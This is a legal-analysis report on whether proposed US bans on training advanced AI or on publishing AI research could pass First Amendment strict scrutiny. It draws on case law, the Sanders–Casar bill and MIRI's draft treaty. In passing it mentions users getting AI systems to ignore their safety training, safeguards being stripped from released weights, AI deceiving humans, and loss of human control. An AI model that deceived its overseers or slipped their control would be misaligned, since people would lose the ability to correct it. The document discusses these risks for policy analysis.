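# Whether preventing human extinction from AI could satisfy strict scrutiny under the First Amendment

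## The strict scrutiny test and the two kinds of AI ban it would judge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts still let the government restrict speech if it has a good enough reason and writes the law carefully enough. They judge this using several tests, some much harder to pass than others. Strict scrutiny is the hardest of the general-purpose tests. To pass it, the government must prove that its law serves a compelling interest, meaning a purpose of the highest importance, and that no alternative less harmful to speech would serve that purpose as well.

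Some AI researchers, company employees and lawmakers fear that advanced AI could kill every human being. Some of them want a law against building it, and some would also ban publication of the research behind it. Both laws would raise First Amendment questions. Research papers are plainly speech. It is less clear whether AI systems are, but people write the code that trains a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and choose the text it learns from, and the model produces text. A company or scientist who sued could therefore argue that either ban restricts speech. If the judge applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to defend its ban as necessary to prevent human extinction, and no court has decided whether it could.

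### How a court picks the test

Suppose several drivers have crashed on a town's main road, and the council comes to believe that roadside signs are distracting drivers. What a court would require of the council depends on how it responds.

A town that bans political signs along the road has passed a content-based law, one that singles out speech for its subject, message or ideas. A police officer cannot enforce it without reading the signs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, gives the standard rule that courts presume such a law unconstitutional unless it survives strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's sign code.

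Suppose the council instead limits the size of every sign near a junction, whatever the sign says. That law is content-neutral, so courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs only to show that it has an important interest, that the law fits that interest reasonably closely, and that people have other ways to communicate their message. Mark and Scher list highway safety among the interests that courts have accepted as important, so the council would probably win. Courts also apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that target conduct but incidentally restrict some speech, such as a ban on parking trailers on the verge, even if one carries a campaign banner.

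If the council lowers the speed limit, it has not regulated speech. A court then applies rational basis review, the lowest level of review, and asks only whether a reasonable legislature could have thought the law useful. Salib points out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, that courts treat limits on some activities that only contribute to speech, such as gathering information, about as leniently.

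The level of scrutiny determines which side has the burden of proof. The government must justify its law under strict or intermediate scrutiny, but under rational basis review the challenger must show that the law has no reasonable basis, and rarely succeeds. The burden matters a good deal when the facts are uncertain, because doubt counts against the side that has it. Under strict scrutiny, a judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced should therefore rule against the government.

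Salib gives two reasons why judges should be much harder on the ban on political signs than on the size limit, even though the council wants to prevent the same crashes with both. First, to restrict speech directly, an official has to pick out the ideas that people may not express, which is the power the First Amendment guards against most. Second, direct restrictions tend to be total. A punk band can comply with a noise ordinance by playing in the afternoon or turning the amplifier down, but a ban on punk rock applies wherever, whenever and however quietly the band plays. Likewise, the campaigner can still put up a smaller sign under the size limit, but the ban on political signs keeps her from putting up any campaign sign on that road.

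### Strict scrutiny, step by step

Suppose the council chose to ban political signs, and a resident sues. The court will strike down the ordinance unless the council satisfies every part of strict scrutiny.

To survive strict scrutiny, a law must first serve a compelling interest. A council's wish to keep its roadside verges tidy would not qualify. Preventing road deaths has a much better claim, but even then the council could not be sure, because courts usually call highway safety "important", which is the term used in intermediate scrutiny. An AI ban looks strong on this requirement, since human survival is about as weighty a purpose as anyone could name.

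But an important purpose in the abstract is not enough. In its 2011 ruling on violent video games, the Supreme Court required the government to identify an "actual problem" in need of solving. The council would have to show that political signs contribute to the crashes, using evidence such as accident reports or studies of drivers. A general feeling that signs are distracting would not be enough. This step is harder for an AI ban. Human extinction from AI has not happened and could not be studied afterwards, so the government would have to rely on a predictive judgment, meaning a forecast of harm. The Supreme Court has differed from case to case on how much deference judges owe to such a forecast, that is, how far they should accept another branch's view of the facts.

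The law must also be narrowly tailored, meaning that it closely fits its purpose. A law can fail this requirement in two ways. One is to be overinclusive, which means restricting speech that does not cause the harm. The council's ordinance is plainly overinclusive because it forbids even a small placard on a straight stretch of road where nobody has ever crashed. Salib thinks overinclusiveness would be a serious difficulty for AI safety laws. Users regularly persuade AI systems to ignore their safety training, so a regulator who wants to stop a system from explaining how to make the nerve agent VX may also need to penalize it for explaining how to make tear gas or rat poison, since those answers are a sign that it could give more dangerous ones. Citing *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), he suggests that a law with such a safety margin might fail strict scrutiny.

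The ordinance is also underinclusive because it allows other things that cause the same harm, such as a car wash's flashing billboard right beside the junction. Judges object to this partly because drivers will go on crashing, and partly because restricting only political signs suggests that distraction may not be the council's real concern. A US ban on advanced AI would invite at least the first objection if the same work continued abroad.

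Last, the council must show that it chose the least restrictive means. The resident will say that the council could have capped the size and brightness of all signs, or installed a traffic light, without banning anybody's message. The council can reject an alternative that would save fewer lives, but it has the burden of proving that the alternative would save fewer.

Courts require laws to be "narrowly tailored" under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, but the requirement is weaker under intermediate scrutiny. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a content-neutral case, the Supreme Court accepted a rule that was not substantially broader than necessary. Even under strict scrutiny, narrowly tailored does not mean "perfectly tailored", as the Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), which Mark and Scher quote. Some speech laws do survive strict scrutiny, and how much leeway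 the test gives in practice depends on how often that happens.

A law restricting speech can face obstacles besides strict scrutiny. If the council required residents to submit the wording of each sign for approval before putting it up, that would be a prior restraint, an order or rule that forbids a communication before anyone makes it. Courts apply a separate and harsher presumption against prior restraints, and for an outright ban on publication they want the government to show that the harm is almost certain and imminent. A law could in principle serve a compelling interest and still be struck down as a prior restraint.

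### The training ban

In this report, a training ban is a law that forbids creating AI models above a stated size or capability. One such bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on September 23, 2026. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but a criminal statute needs a more precise definition. The bill has two, and a system need meet only one, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Building or deploying either kind would be permanently illegal.

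The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, and this pause would reach much further in the short run. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures how much computation went into making a model. A legal limit based on this total is called a compute threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary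 from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The earlier summary defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and it included systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition reported for the bill itself is much narrower, covering systems that beat humans in most domains. Critics still think it covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) includes the objection that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is in effect an argument that the bill is overinclusive. Casar has partly invited this objection by highlighting a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their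 own functions.

The sponsors are also concerned about harms other than extinction. Roll Call reports that Sanders worries about a Chernobyl-scale disaster and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. A court would have to consider whether each part of the law served the interest the government relied on, and a rule that makes sense as financial regulation may be poorly tailored to preventing extinction. A judge is unlikely to consider these questions soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

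The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a stricter proposal. It starts from the view, set out in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and dangerous research, and would verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Because the proposal is a draft treaty, an American court would review the statute Congress passed to carry it out.

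MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the draft agreement's limits on AI training. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A run at the upper threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI concedes that this threshold is far below the computation used to train today's leading models, which it does not think are dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the threshold low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement leaves room for exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

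The Sanders and Casar pause starts at ten times as much computation as MIRI's prohibition. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model that MIRI puts at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, falls between the two thresholds, so a developer could train an equivalent model under the bill's pause but not under MIRI's draft treaty. A 2025 Senate bill sets a third threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers above it would have to submit their models to Department of Energy testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A court weighing a training ban could consider this testing requirement as a less restrictive alternative.

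### The publication ban

A publication ban forbids the release of AI research findings, code or model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). No bill for such a ban is as developed as the Sanders and Casar bill, but Mark and Scher analyze a scheme in enough detail to test against strict scrutiny. They borrow it from the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a physicist with no government job or security clearance. In the AI version, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including work done entirely outside government. Researchers could publish a classified finding only after the government declassified it, and anyone who published sooner would face consequences like those for releasing other classified information.

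The scheme assumes that people can evade a ban on training. Mark and Scher suggest that chips are like uranium and better algorithms are like nuclear physics, and that publishing a more efficient algorithm helps everyone, including people who intend to ignore the ban. They point out that scientists thought of withholding research before governments did. Around 1940, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb.

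Classification covers findings, but for finished models Mark and Scher discuss a separate tool, approval regulation. This is a licensing system in which developers must show that a model is safe before they train it, release its weights or sell access to it. A flat ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would go further. The analysis is preliminary. MIRI, where Scher works, describes it in a note to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) as a mentored project outside its team's expertise and a starting point for later work.

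The two bans are enforced differently, which matters for the choice of test. Under the classification scheme, an official has to read a paper and decide whether its subject is forbidden, like the police officer reading the signs. An official can apply a compute threshold by counting operations, without considering what the model outputs.

### Why strict scrutiny might not apply at all

The sections that follow assume that a court has already decided that strict scrutiny applies to both bans. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and the assumption favors the challengers, particularly for the training ban.

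The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required a license before he could publish his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with him that source code, the form that programmers write and read, can be protected expression. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher read the opinion as refusing protection to object code, the machine-readable form, but the panel left that question open. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and added that judges should take account of what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting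 it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

Several scholars think AI models have an even weaker claim to First Amendment protection than code does. Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers: its makers did not have the answer in mind, the user asked because she wanted something she had not thought of, and the system has no constitutional rights of its own. With Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, he extended the argument to weights in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 defense of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They say that humans neither write the weights nor can read them. They would treat AI mostly as a tool for expression, which usually means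 intermediate scrutiny, though they agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticize the government. Mark and Scher take a similar view of weights, which they compare to object code. But they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and it certainly protects academic research, so the argument for applying strict scrutiny to the publication ban is much more direct.

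Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes almost exactly the opposite view. He argues that algorithms are instructions for doing something and mostly deserve the middle test. A language model's weights, however, are data that encode an enormous body of human speech, which people selected and arranged with care, and the Supreme Court protects curated compilations of other people's speech. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read raw weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at a language model's size, which would seem to include a compute threshold. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, bases his argument on the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive communist propaganda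 from China without first having to request it from the post office, and Barthold sees no reason why a chatbot's answers should get less protection. He also treats a company's choices about training data and guardrails as editorial judgment, like a newspaper's. His argument is about what AI systems may say, so it would need a further step to apply to a law against building them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, one of the first to face even the narrower question about AI speech, refused to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The case later settled.

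## How often speech laws survive strict scrutiny

In 1972 the legal scholar Gerald Gunther described strict scrutiny as "strict" in theory and fatal in fact, a phrase American lawyers still repeat. If that were always true, no evidence about AI could save a speech law under this test. The Supreme Court has recently come close to endorsing Gunther's view, but the lower federal courts, which decide far more of these cases, have a more mixed record.

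### The Supreme Court's count

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) that the U.S. Supreme Court had only once held, in a First Amendment case, that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it. He was writing for a six-justice majority that upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that their visitors are adults. The one case he cited was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations. Thomas called even *Holder* an unusual application of the test, because the justices had deferred to the executive branch's view of the facts on national security and foreign affairs.

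Thomas was answering the challengers when he stressed how harsh the test is. They wanted strict scrutiny for websites without seeming to threaten the age checks that shops have long made before selling pornography, so they argued that those checks would almost surely survive it. Thomas, writing for the justices who upheld the law, replied that strict scrutiny works only if it is fatal in fact "absent truly extraordinary circumstances", and that courts therefore cannot use it on laws that everybody accepts.

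The opinion does not define "truly extraordinary circumstances". A government defending an AI ban would argue that a threat to the whole human race must qualify if anything does. That seems right, but the government would still have to prove the threat, and *Paxton* suggests that could be difficult. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors even though the justices doubted that the legislature's finding of harm was an accepted scientific fact. Thomas observed in *Paxton* that they could not have put that doubt aside so easily under strict scrutiny.

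Thomas's figure of one makes sense as a count of precedents that still stand, but it understates how often the justices have upheld a speech law under strict scrutiny. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), a majority said it was applying strict scrutiny and upheld a ban on corporations spending their general funds to support candidates. The Court overruled *Austin* in 2010.

### Two near misses: *Williams-Yulee* and *Burson*

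*Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) is the obvious candidate for a second case in which a speech law survived strict scrutiny. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a lawyer running for a county judgeship in Florida, signed a letter asking for campaign contributions, mailed it to voters and posted it online. Florida, like most states that elect judges, barred judicial candidates from personally asking for money, though their campaign committees could ask for them. The state disciplined her. She argued that the rule violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four.

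Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that Florida had a compelling interest in public confidence in its judges, though he conceded that this interest was hard to define and that no documentary record could prove it. Williams-Yulee argued that the rule restricted both too little speech and too much. She said it was underinclusive because the candidate's committee could still solicit the same lawyers and the candidate could send them thank-you notes. Roberts answered that a state need not address every part of a problem at once, and that Florida had targeted the conduct most likely to damage confidence, the candidate's own request for money.

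She also said that the rule was overinclusive, because a mass mailing doesn't pressure anyone the way a judicial candidate does when asking a lawyer for money face to face. Roberts declined to sort requests into more and less dangerous kinds. He reasoned that any line would leave some doubtful cases near it, and that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. He also rejected the alternatives she offered, such as limiting contributions or having judges withdraw from cases involving donors.

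This reasoning would help a government defend a compute threshold, since any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But *Paxton* discounts the case in a footnote. Only four of the five justices in the majority thought strict scrutiny applied to Florida's rule. The fifth, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought states had "substantial latitude" over campaign money in judicial elections, so in her view Florida did not need to meet the test.

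The footnote weakens the precedent less than it may seem to. Thomas acknowledges that a bare majority held that the rule survived strict scrutiny. Only the prior conclusion, that strict scrutiny applied, lacked a majority. Five justices supported the part of the opinion that includes the passage on imperfect tailoring, so government lawyers can still cite it. The challengers will point out that the deciding vote came from a justice who would have used a less demanding test.

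*Burson v. Freeman* (1992) has a similar weakness. Tennessee prohibited campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place but allowed other kinds of speech there, so the rule was content-based. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and upheld it. Justice Antonin Scalia cast the fifth vote to uphold it because he thought strict scrutiny did not apply. Richard Fallon, a Harvard constitutional scholar, uses the case in *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007) as an example of a relaxed version of the test. He writes that the four justices demanded little evidence of intimidation or fraud and did not press Tennessee to explain why the zone had to be 100 feet. But they could rely on a long history of election abuses. A government trying to prevent human extinction has no such history, so *Burson* helps it more in justifying the exact scope of a restriction than in proving that the restriction is needed.

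### Strict scrutiny since *Paxton*

The Supreme Court returned to strict scrutiny in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, wanted to help young clients who hoped for such a change. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational basis review, which it easily passed.

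Eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, as applied to Chiles, the law regulated speech according to viewpoint, because it let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Colorado could satisfy strict scrutiny and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that standard, so the ruling does not change Thomas's count.

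SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted that the ban would fail, but Techdirt's *In Chiles V. Salazar The Supreme Court Issues A Bad Good First Amendment Decision* said it might survive. The article also warned about the effect on other cases. States regulate much of what doctors and lawyers say to clients, and if judges must apply strict scrutiny to all of those rules and then uphold most of them, the test may become weaker for everyone. Thomas had refused to apply strict scrutiny to age checks for much the same reason.

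The case also resembles the AI question in one respect. Colorado says it acted on mounting evidence that conversion therapy is associated with depression and suicide attempts among teenagers. Nobody disputes that preventing suicide is important, but a court applying strict scrutiny still has to decide whether this kind of evidence is good enough.

### A census of the lower courts

The Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny too rarely for its cases to settle how the test works in practice. Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, counted only 12 applications by the Court between 1990 and 2003, across all constitutional rights. He therefore looked for every published federal court decision applying the test in those years.

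Winkler searched a database for "strict scrutiny" and similar phrases, which returned more than 4,000 opinions. Each had to be read to check whether the judge had actually applied the test. He kept only final rulings on whether a law was constitutional, which excluded preliminary injunctions. When a higher court had published a later ruling on the same question, he counted only that ruling. If a court judged two provisions in a single case, he counted two applications. He decided in advance that Gunther would be right to call the test fatal if fewer than 10% of laws survived.

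The government won 137 of the 459 applications he counted, or 30%. Religious liberty cases raise the average, since laws survived in 59% of them. Speech cases had the lowest survival rate of the five areas of law he studied. Courts upheld the restrictions in 22% of 222 applications, which is still twice his cutoff. The results varied a great deal with the kind of speech law.

| Type of speech law | Upheld | Applications |
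|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to court proceedings and records | 13 | 26 |
| Limits on charitable solicitation | 6 | 12 |
| Indecency laws | 5 | 15 |
| Campaign speech laws | 20 | 82 |
| Viewpoint-based exclusion from public forums | 1 | 28 |
| Sign ordinances | 0 | 18 |
| Other speech restrictions | 4 | 41 |

None of the 18 sign ordinances survived, so the town council that banned political signs to prevent crashes would very likely have lost. Even when judges saw some value in the traffic safety argument, they usually found the laws badly underinclusive, because a "for sale" sign can distract a driver as easily as a candidate's name.

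An AI ban fits none of the named groups, so the closest match by subject is probably the last row, in which courts upheld 4 of 41 restrictions, or 10%. But that row is a mix of unusual laws, including bans on fortune-telling, limits on renting violent video games to minors, a law against trading cards of notorious criminals, and a rule about what midwives could say to women in labor (which was upheld). A low success rate for laws like these is weak evidence of how a judge would respond to a claim that millions or billions of lives were at stake.

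### Why federal laws did better

The most encouraging result for Congress is that federal laws survived strict scrutiny more often than state and local ones. Across all rights, courts upheld 49% of the acts of Congress they examined and 50% of all federal measures, compared with 29% of state measures and 17% of local ones. Winkler found a wider gap in speech cases, where 59% of federal restrictions survived, compared with 21% of state restrictions and 4% of local ones.

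It is surprising that courts uphold federal speech laws more often than state and local ones, because the First Amendment was written to restrain Congress and the strict scrutiny test is no more lenient for federal laws. Judges seem to have trusted the federal government more. Differences in the types of law each government passes, such as town sign ordinances, don't seem to fully explain the gap, because Winkler also found it within particular types of law. Courts upheld half of the federal indecency laws and a quarter of the state ones, and they upheld every federal campaign speech law in the sample.

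The 59% comes from only 37 applications, and 20 of those concerned access to court proceedings and records. These cases are a poor guide to an AI ban because the restriction is often another judge's order, and it limits what reporters can see without forbidding them to publish what they learn elsewhere. Restrictions survived about ten of the other 17 applications, which is nearly the same rate but a very small sample. The campaign rulings are also less reliable now. One upheld limits on corporate and union election advertising in 2003, but the Supreme Court overturned the corporate limits in 2010.

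### What the rates can predict

The historical survival rate is 10% if an AI ban counts as a miscellaneous speech restriction and 59% if it counts as a federal one, and the data don't show which classification matters more. No group in the table consists of laws meant to prevent a global catastrophe. For these reasons, none of the percentages is a reliable estimate of the probability that an AI ban would survive.

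The sample is also selective because it leaves out laws so plainly valid that nobody sues over them, and laws so plainly invalid that the government never enacts them or gives up before a final ruling. Winkler adds that judges are probably more likely to publish an opinion when they strike a law down than when they uphold it, so his census may miss some laws that were upheld.

But the average survival rate fell over time, from just over 40% in 1990 to 1992 to 20% in 2001 to 2003, even though the Supreme Court said in 1995 that it wished to dispel the notion that strict scrutiny was fatal in fact. The data end more than 20 years ago, and the Court has since told lower courts in *Paxton* that the test should be fatal in all but extraordinary cases. A government lawyer therefore cannot assume that today's judges will be as lenient as those of the early 1990s.

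The census is a better guide to which part of the test the government would be likely to fail. Courts struck down 62 campaign speech laws, and Winkler could identify the decisive part of the test in 57 of those cases. In 47 of the 57, the court accepted that the government had a compelling interest, usually in preventing corruption, but struck the law down because it did not fit that interest closely enough. In all but one of the indecency cases, judges agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest, but they still struck down two thirds of the laws, typically because a less restrictive alternative was available.

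Sign ordinances failed for a different reason. In 14 of the 18 cases, the court did not find the town's purpose compelling. A law to prevent human extinction looks much more like the child protection laws. Most of those failed even though almost everyone accepted their purpose and the main dispute was rarely whether the danger was real.

### Three tests with one name

Strict scrutiny is almost impossible to pass in some cases and fairly easy in others. Fallon argues that this is because judges are using three different tests, all described in the same words about compelling interests and narrow tailoring. The Supreme Court has never chosen among them.

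Under the harshest version of strict scrutiny, the government may infringe a basic right only to avert a catastrophe or something close to one. Scalia took this position in a 1989 case about racial preferences, saying that only an emergency posing "imminent danger to life and limb" could justify a state in classifying people by race. His example was a prison race riot, when guards might have to separate inmates. Thomas took a similar view in a 2003 case on university admissions. He expressed much the same idea in *Paxton* with his phrase about extraordinary circumstances, and five other justices joined that opinion.

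The second version is a balancing test weighted in favor of the constitutional right. The judge asks whether the law's benefits are large enough to justify the intrusion on that right, and the government can win without pointing to a catastrophe. Fallon puts *Burson*, *Austin* and many of the older religious liberty cases in this category, which fits the high survival rate Winkler found in religious liberty cases.

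Under the third version, courts use strict scrutiny to look for forbidden motives. A government that bans one kind of speech may dislike the message and be using safety as a cover. That suspicion is weaker if the ban closely fits a very important purpose, and stronger if the ban is underinclusive. The Supreme Court gave this rationale in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), when it struck down a ban on certain insults based on race and other listed characteristics.

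Each version would make a court focus on a different part of the case for an AI ban. Under the catastrophe version, extinction is far worse than the examples Scalia and Thomas gave, but those emergencies were under way or imminent, and a judge might insist on the same immediacy. Under the balancing version, a judge could give weight to an uncertain harm because it would be so large, but would also consider how much valuable research the ban would stop. Under the motive version, whether Congress sincerely feared extinction would matter a good deal, perhaps more than whether it was right. Exemptions for favored companies would especially weaken the government's case by casting doubt on that sincerity.

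Fallon concluded that the versions of strict scrutiny don't each apply to a separate area of law. The Court usually applies a nearly fatal version in speech cases, but *Burson* and *Austin* are exceptions. The best explanation he can find is that individual justices change versions according to how much they value the right at issue. This makes an unprecedented case very hard to forecast, because two justices could agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about what the government had to prove.

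Fallon also identifies a problem that all three versions share when a law can only reduce a risk. His example is a rule that singles out certain groups of people for extra checks before they board an airplane. The government has a compelling interest in preventing a catastrophic terrorist attack, but nobody can know in advance whether the checks are necessary or sufficient to prevent one. Less restrictive measures usually exist but are usually somewhat less effective. He argues that, in practice, the judge has to decide whether the reduction in risk justifies the loss of liberty, even if the judge gives that liberty very great weight.

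The Court has also left open whether a law can survive strict scrutiny if no narrower law would work but it restricts a great deal of harmless activity. This matters for any ban that covers a whole class of AI systems. Fallon illustrates the problem with the Second World War order that excluded about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. He supposes, probably contrary to fact, that the order prevented one act of sabotage and that nothing else would have. The order would then have been the least restrictive effective means, but also wildly overinclusive. In some passages the Court suggests that a law is safe if no alternative would work, while in others it treats overinclusiveness as a separate reason to strike a law down. Fallon thinks, however, that even the most stringent version of strict scrutiny would seemingly have to allow an overinclusive law if it averted a true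 catastrophe.

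## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: a ban on aiding terrorist groups that survived

A government defending an AI ban would probably rely most on the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It is the only case Justice Thomas counted in which a speech law survived strict scrutiny, and it concerned future harm. The Court allowed Congress to punish people for teaching peaceful skills to violent groups, even without proof that the lessons would lead to any particular attack.

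### The law and the lessons

In 1996 Congress made it a federal crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization. The Secretary of State designates these organizations. Support includes money, weapons and explosives, but also training, expert advice, services and personnel. Medicine and religious materials are exempt. At the time of the ruling, an offender faced up to 15 years in prison, or up to life if anyone died as a result.

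Two of the groups listed in 1997 were the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups did political and humanitarian work, but they also killed many people. A State Department official put the deaths from the PKK's insurgency at more than 22,000. In January 1996, an LTTE truck bomb at the central bank in Colombo killed 100 people and injured more than 1,400.

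The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organization, wanted to help only with the peaceful work. It planned to train PKK members to resolve disputes using international law and to teach them how to petition bodies such as the United Nations for relief. Other plaintiffs, including a Tamil doctor, had similar plans for the LTTE, though most of these became moot when Sri Lanka's army defeated the group. All of them feared prosecution, so they sued in 1998, before anyone had charged them.

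The Supreme Court agreed to hear the plaintiffs' challenge because they faced a credible threat of prosecution. The government had charged about 150 people under the statute and never ruled out prosecuting the plaintiffs. An AI company could probably also challenge a criminal ban on AI training without first breaking it.

The plaintiffs lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the dissent.

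### A demanding standard without a name

The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and so needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny, but all nine justices disagreed. The law forbade teaching the PKK a "specific skill" but allowed sharing general knowledge, so whether the plaintiffs committed a crime depended on what they said. The government still won, although Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, points out that it had not tried to show that the law could survive a stricter test.

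Roberts described the test as "a more demanding standard" and never called it strict scrutiny. Breyer thought strict scrutiny should apply, but doubted that the law could survive any reasonable test. The Supreme Court later called the test in *Holder* strict scrutiny in *Paxton*, and according to a 2012 Justice Department letter, the Ninth Circuit had read *Holder* the same way.

The missing name matters because Roberts also left out part of the usual analysis. He did not compare the ban with narrower alternatives and explain why each would fail, although Mark and Scher read the opinion as holding that the ban was within the least restrictive means of fighting terrorism. *Holder* is therefore much better authority on how far judges should trust the government's facts than on how closely a ban must fit its purpose.

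### How peaceful help could further violence

Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest, but the plaintiffs disputed that banning their lessons would serve it, because they meant to support only lawful activities. Roberts treated this as a question of fact and accepted the government's answer that even peaceful help makes violence more likely.

Part of his reasoning was that resources are fungible, so if outsiders pay for a group's clinics or do its legal work, the group can spend what it saves on weapons. Terrorist groups also don't reliably separate their charitable funds from their military ones. Outside help can make a group look more legitimate too, which helps it recruit members and raise money.

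Roberts then described how the PKK might misuse these lessons. It could enter peace talks to gain time, recover from its losses and attack again. If it learned to petition for relief, it might obtain money and spend it on violence. Finally, he wrote that Turkey, a NATO ally fighting the PKK, would react sharply to Americans giving the group any kind of help.

The argument about resources applies most easily to the release of model weights. Mark and Scher consider fungibility the crucial point in *Holder*. They argue that someone could strip the safeguards from an openly released model, which would then save dangerous people time, money and expertise. Publishing a training method similarly lowers costs for every developer, including careless ones. But outsiders have not yet gained anything from a model that stays on its developer's servers. To defend a training ban this way, the government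 would have to point to a further risk, such as theft of the weights or a loss of human control over the model.

The government would also start from a weaker position in an AI case. Both sides in *Holder* accepted that the PKK and the LTTE were dangerous, and argued only about whether the lessons added to the danger. AI companies would agree that human survival is a compelling interest, but many would deny that their models threaten it. The government would have to prove both that the danger exists and that the forbidden work contributes to it, and Roberts's reasoning helps mainly with the second.

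### Deference in place of proof

Congress had declared in 1996 that foreign terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them facilitates that conduct. The State Department agreed, and its official Kenneth McKune swore in an affidavit that any material support was highly likely to help a group's violent activities. Roberts held that both judgments deserved deference.

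He reasoned that judges do not begin the day with intelligence briefings, and that the government often confronts changing threats about which information is hard to get. Its conclusions must therefore often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". He called the statute a preventive measure because it punishes aid that makes attacks more likely, before any attack occurs. The government did not have to show that either group was planning to attack the United States, or how a lesson on the United Nations would lead to a bombing.

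A lawyer defending an AI ban could use almost all of this, because AI changes quickly, its effects are hard to assess, and a ban would be preventive.

But Roberts tied his reasoning to the government's efforts to prevent "imminent harms in the context of international affairs and national security". Challengers would argue that extinction from AI is not imminent and that a training run in Texas is not an international affair. Roberts also quoted an older ruling that Congress must legislate in broader terms in foreign relations than it usually does at home, which suggests that a domestic law should get less leeway.

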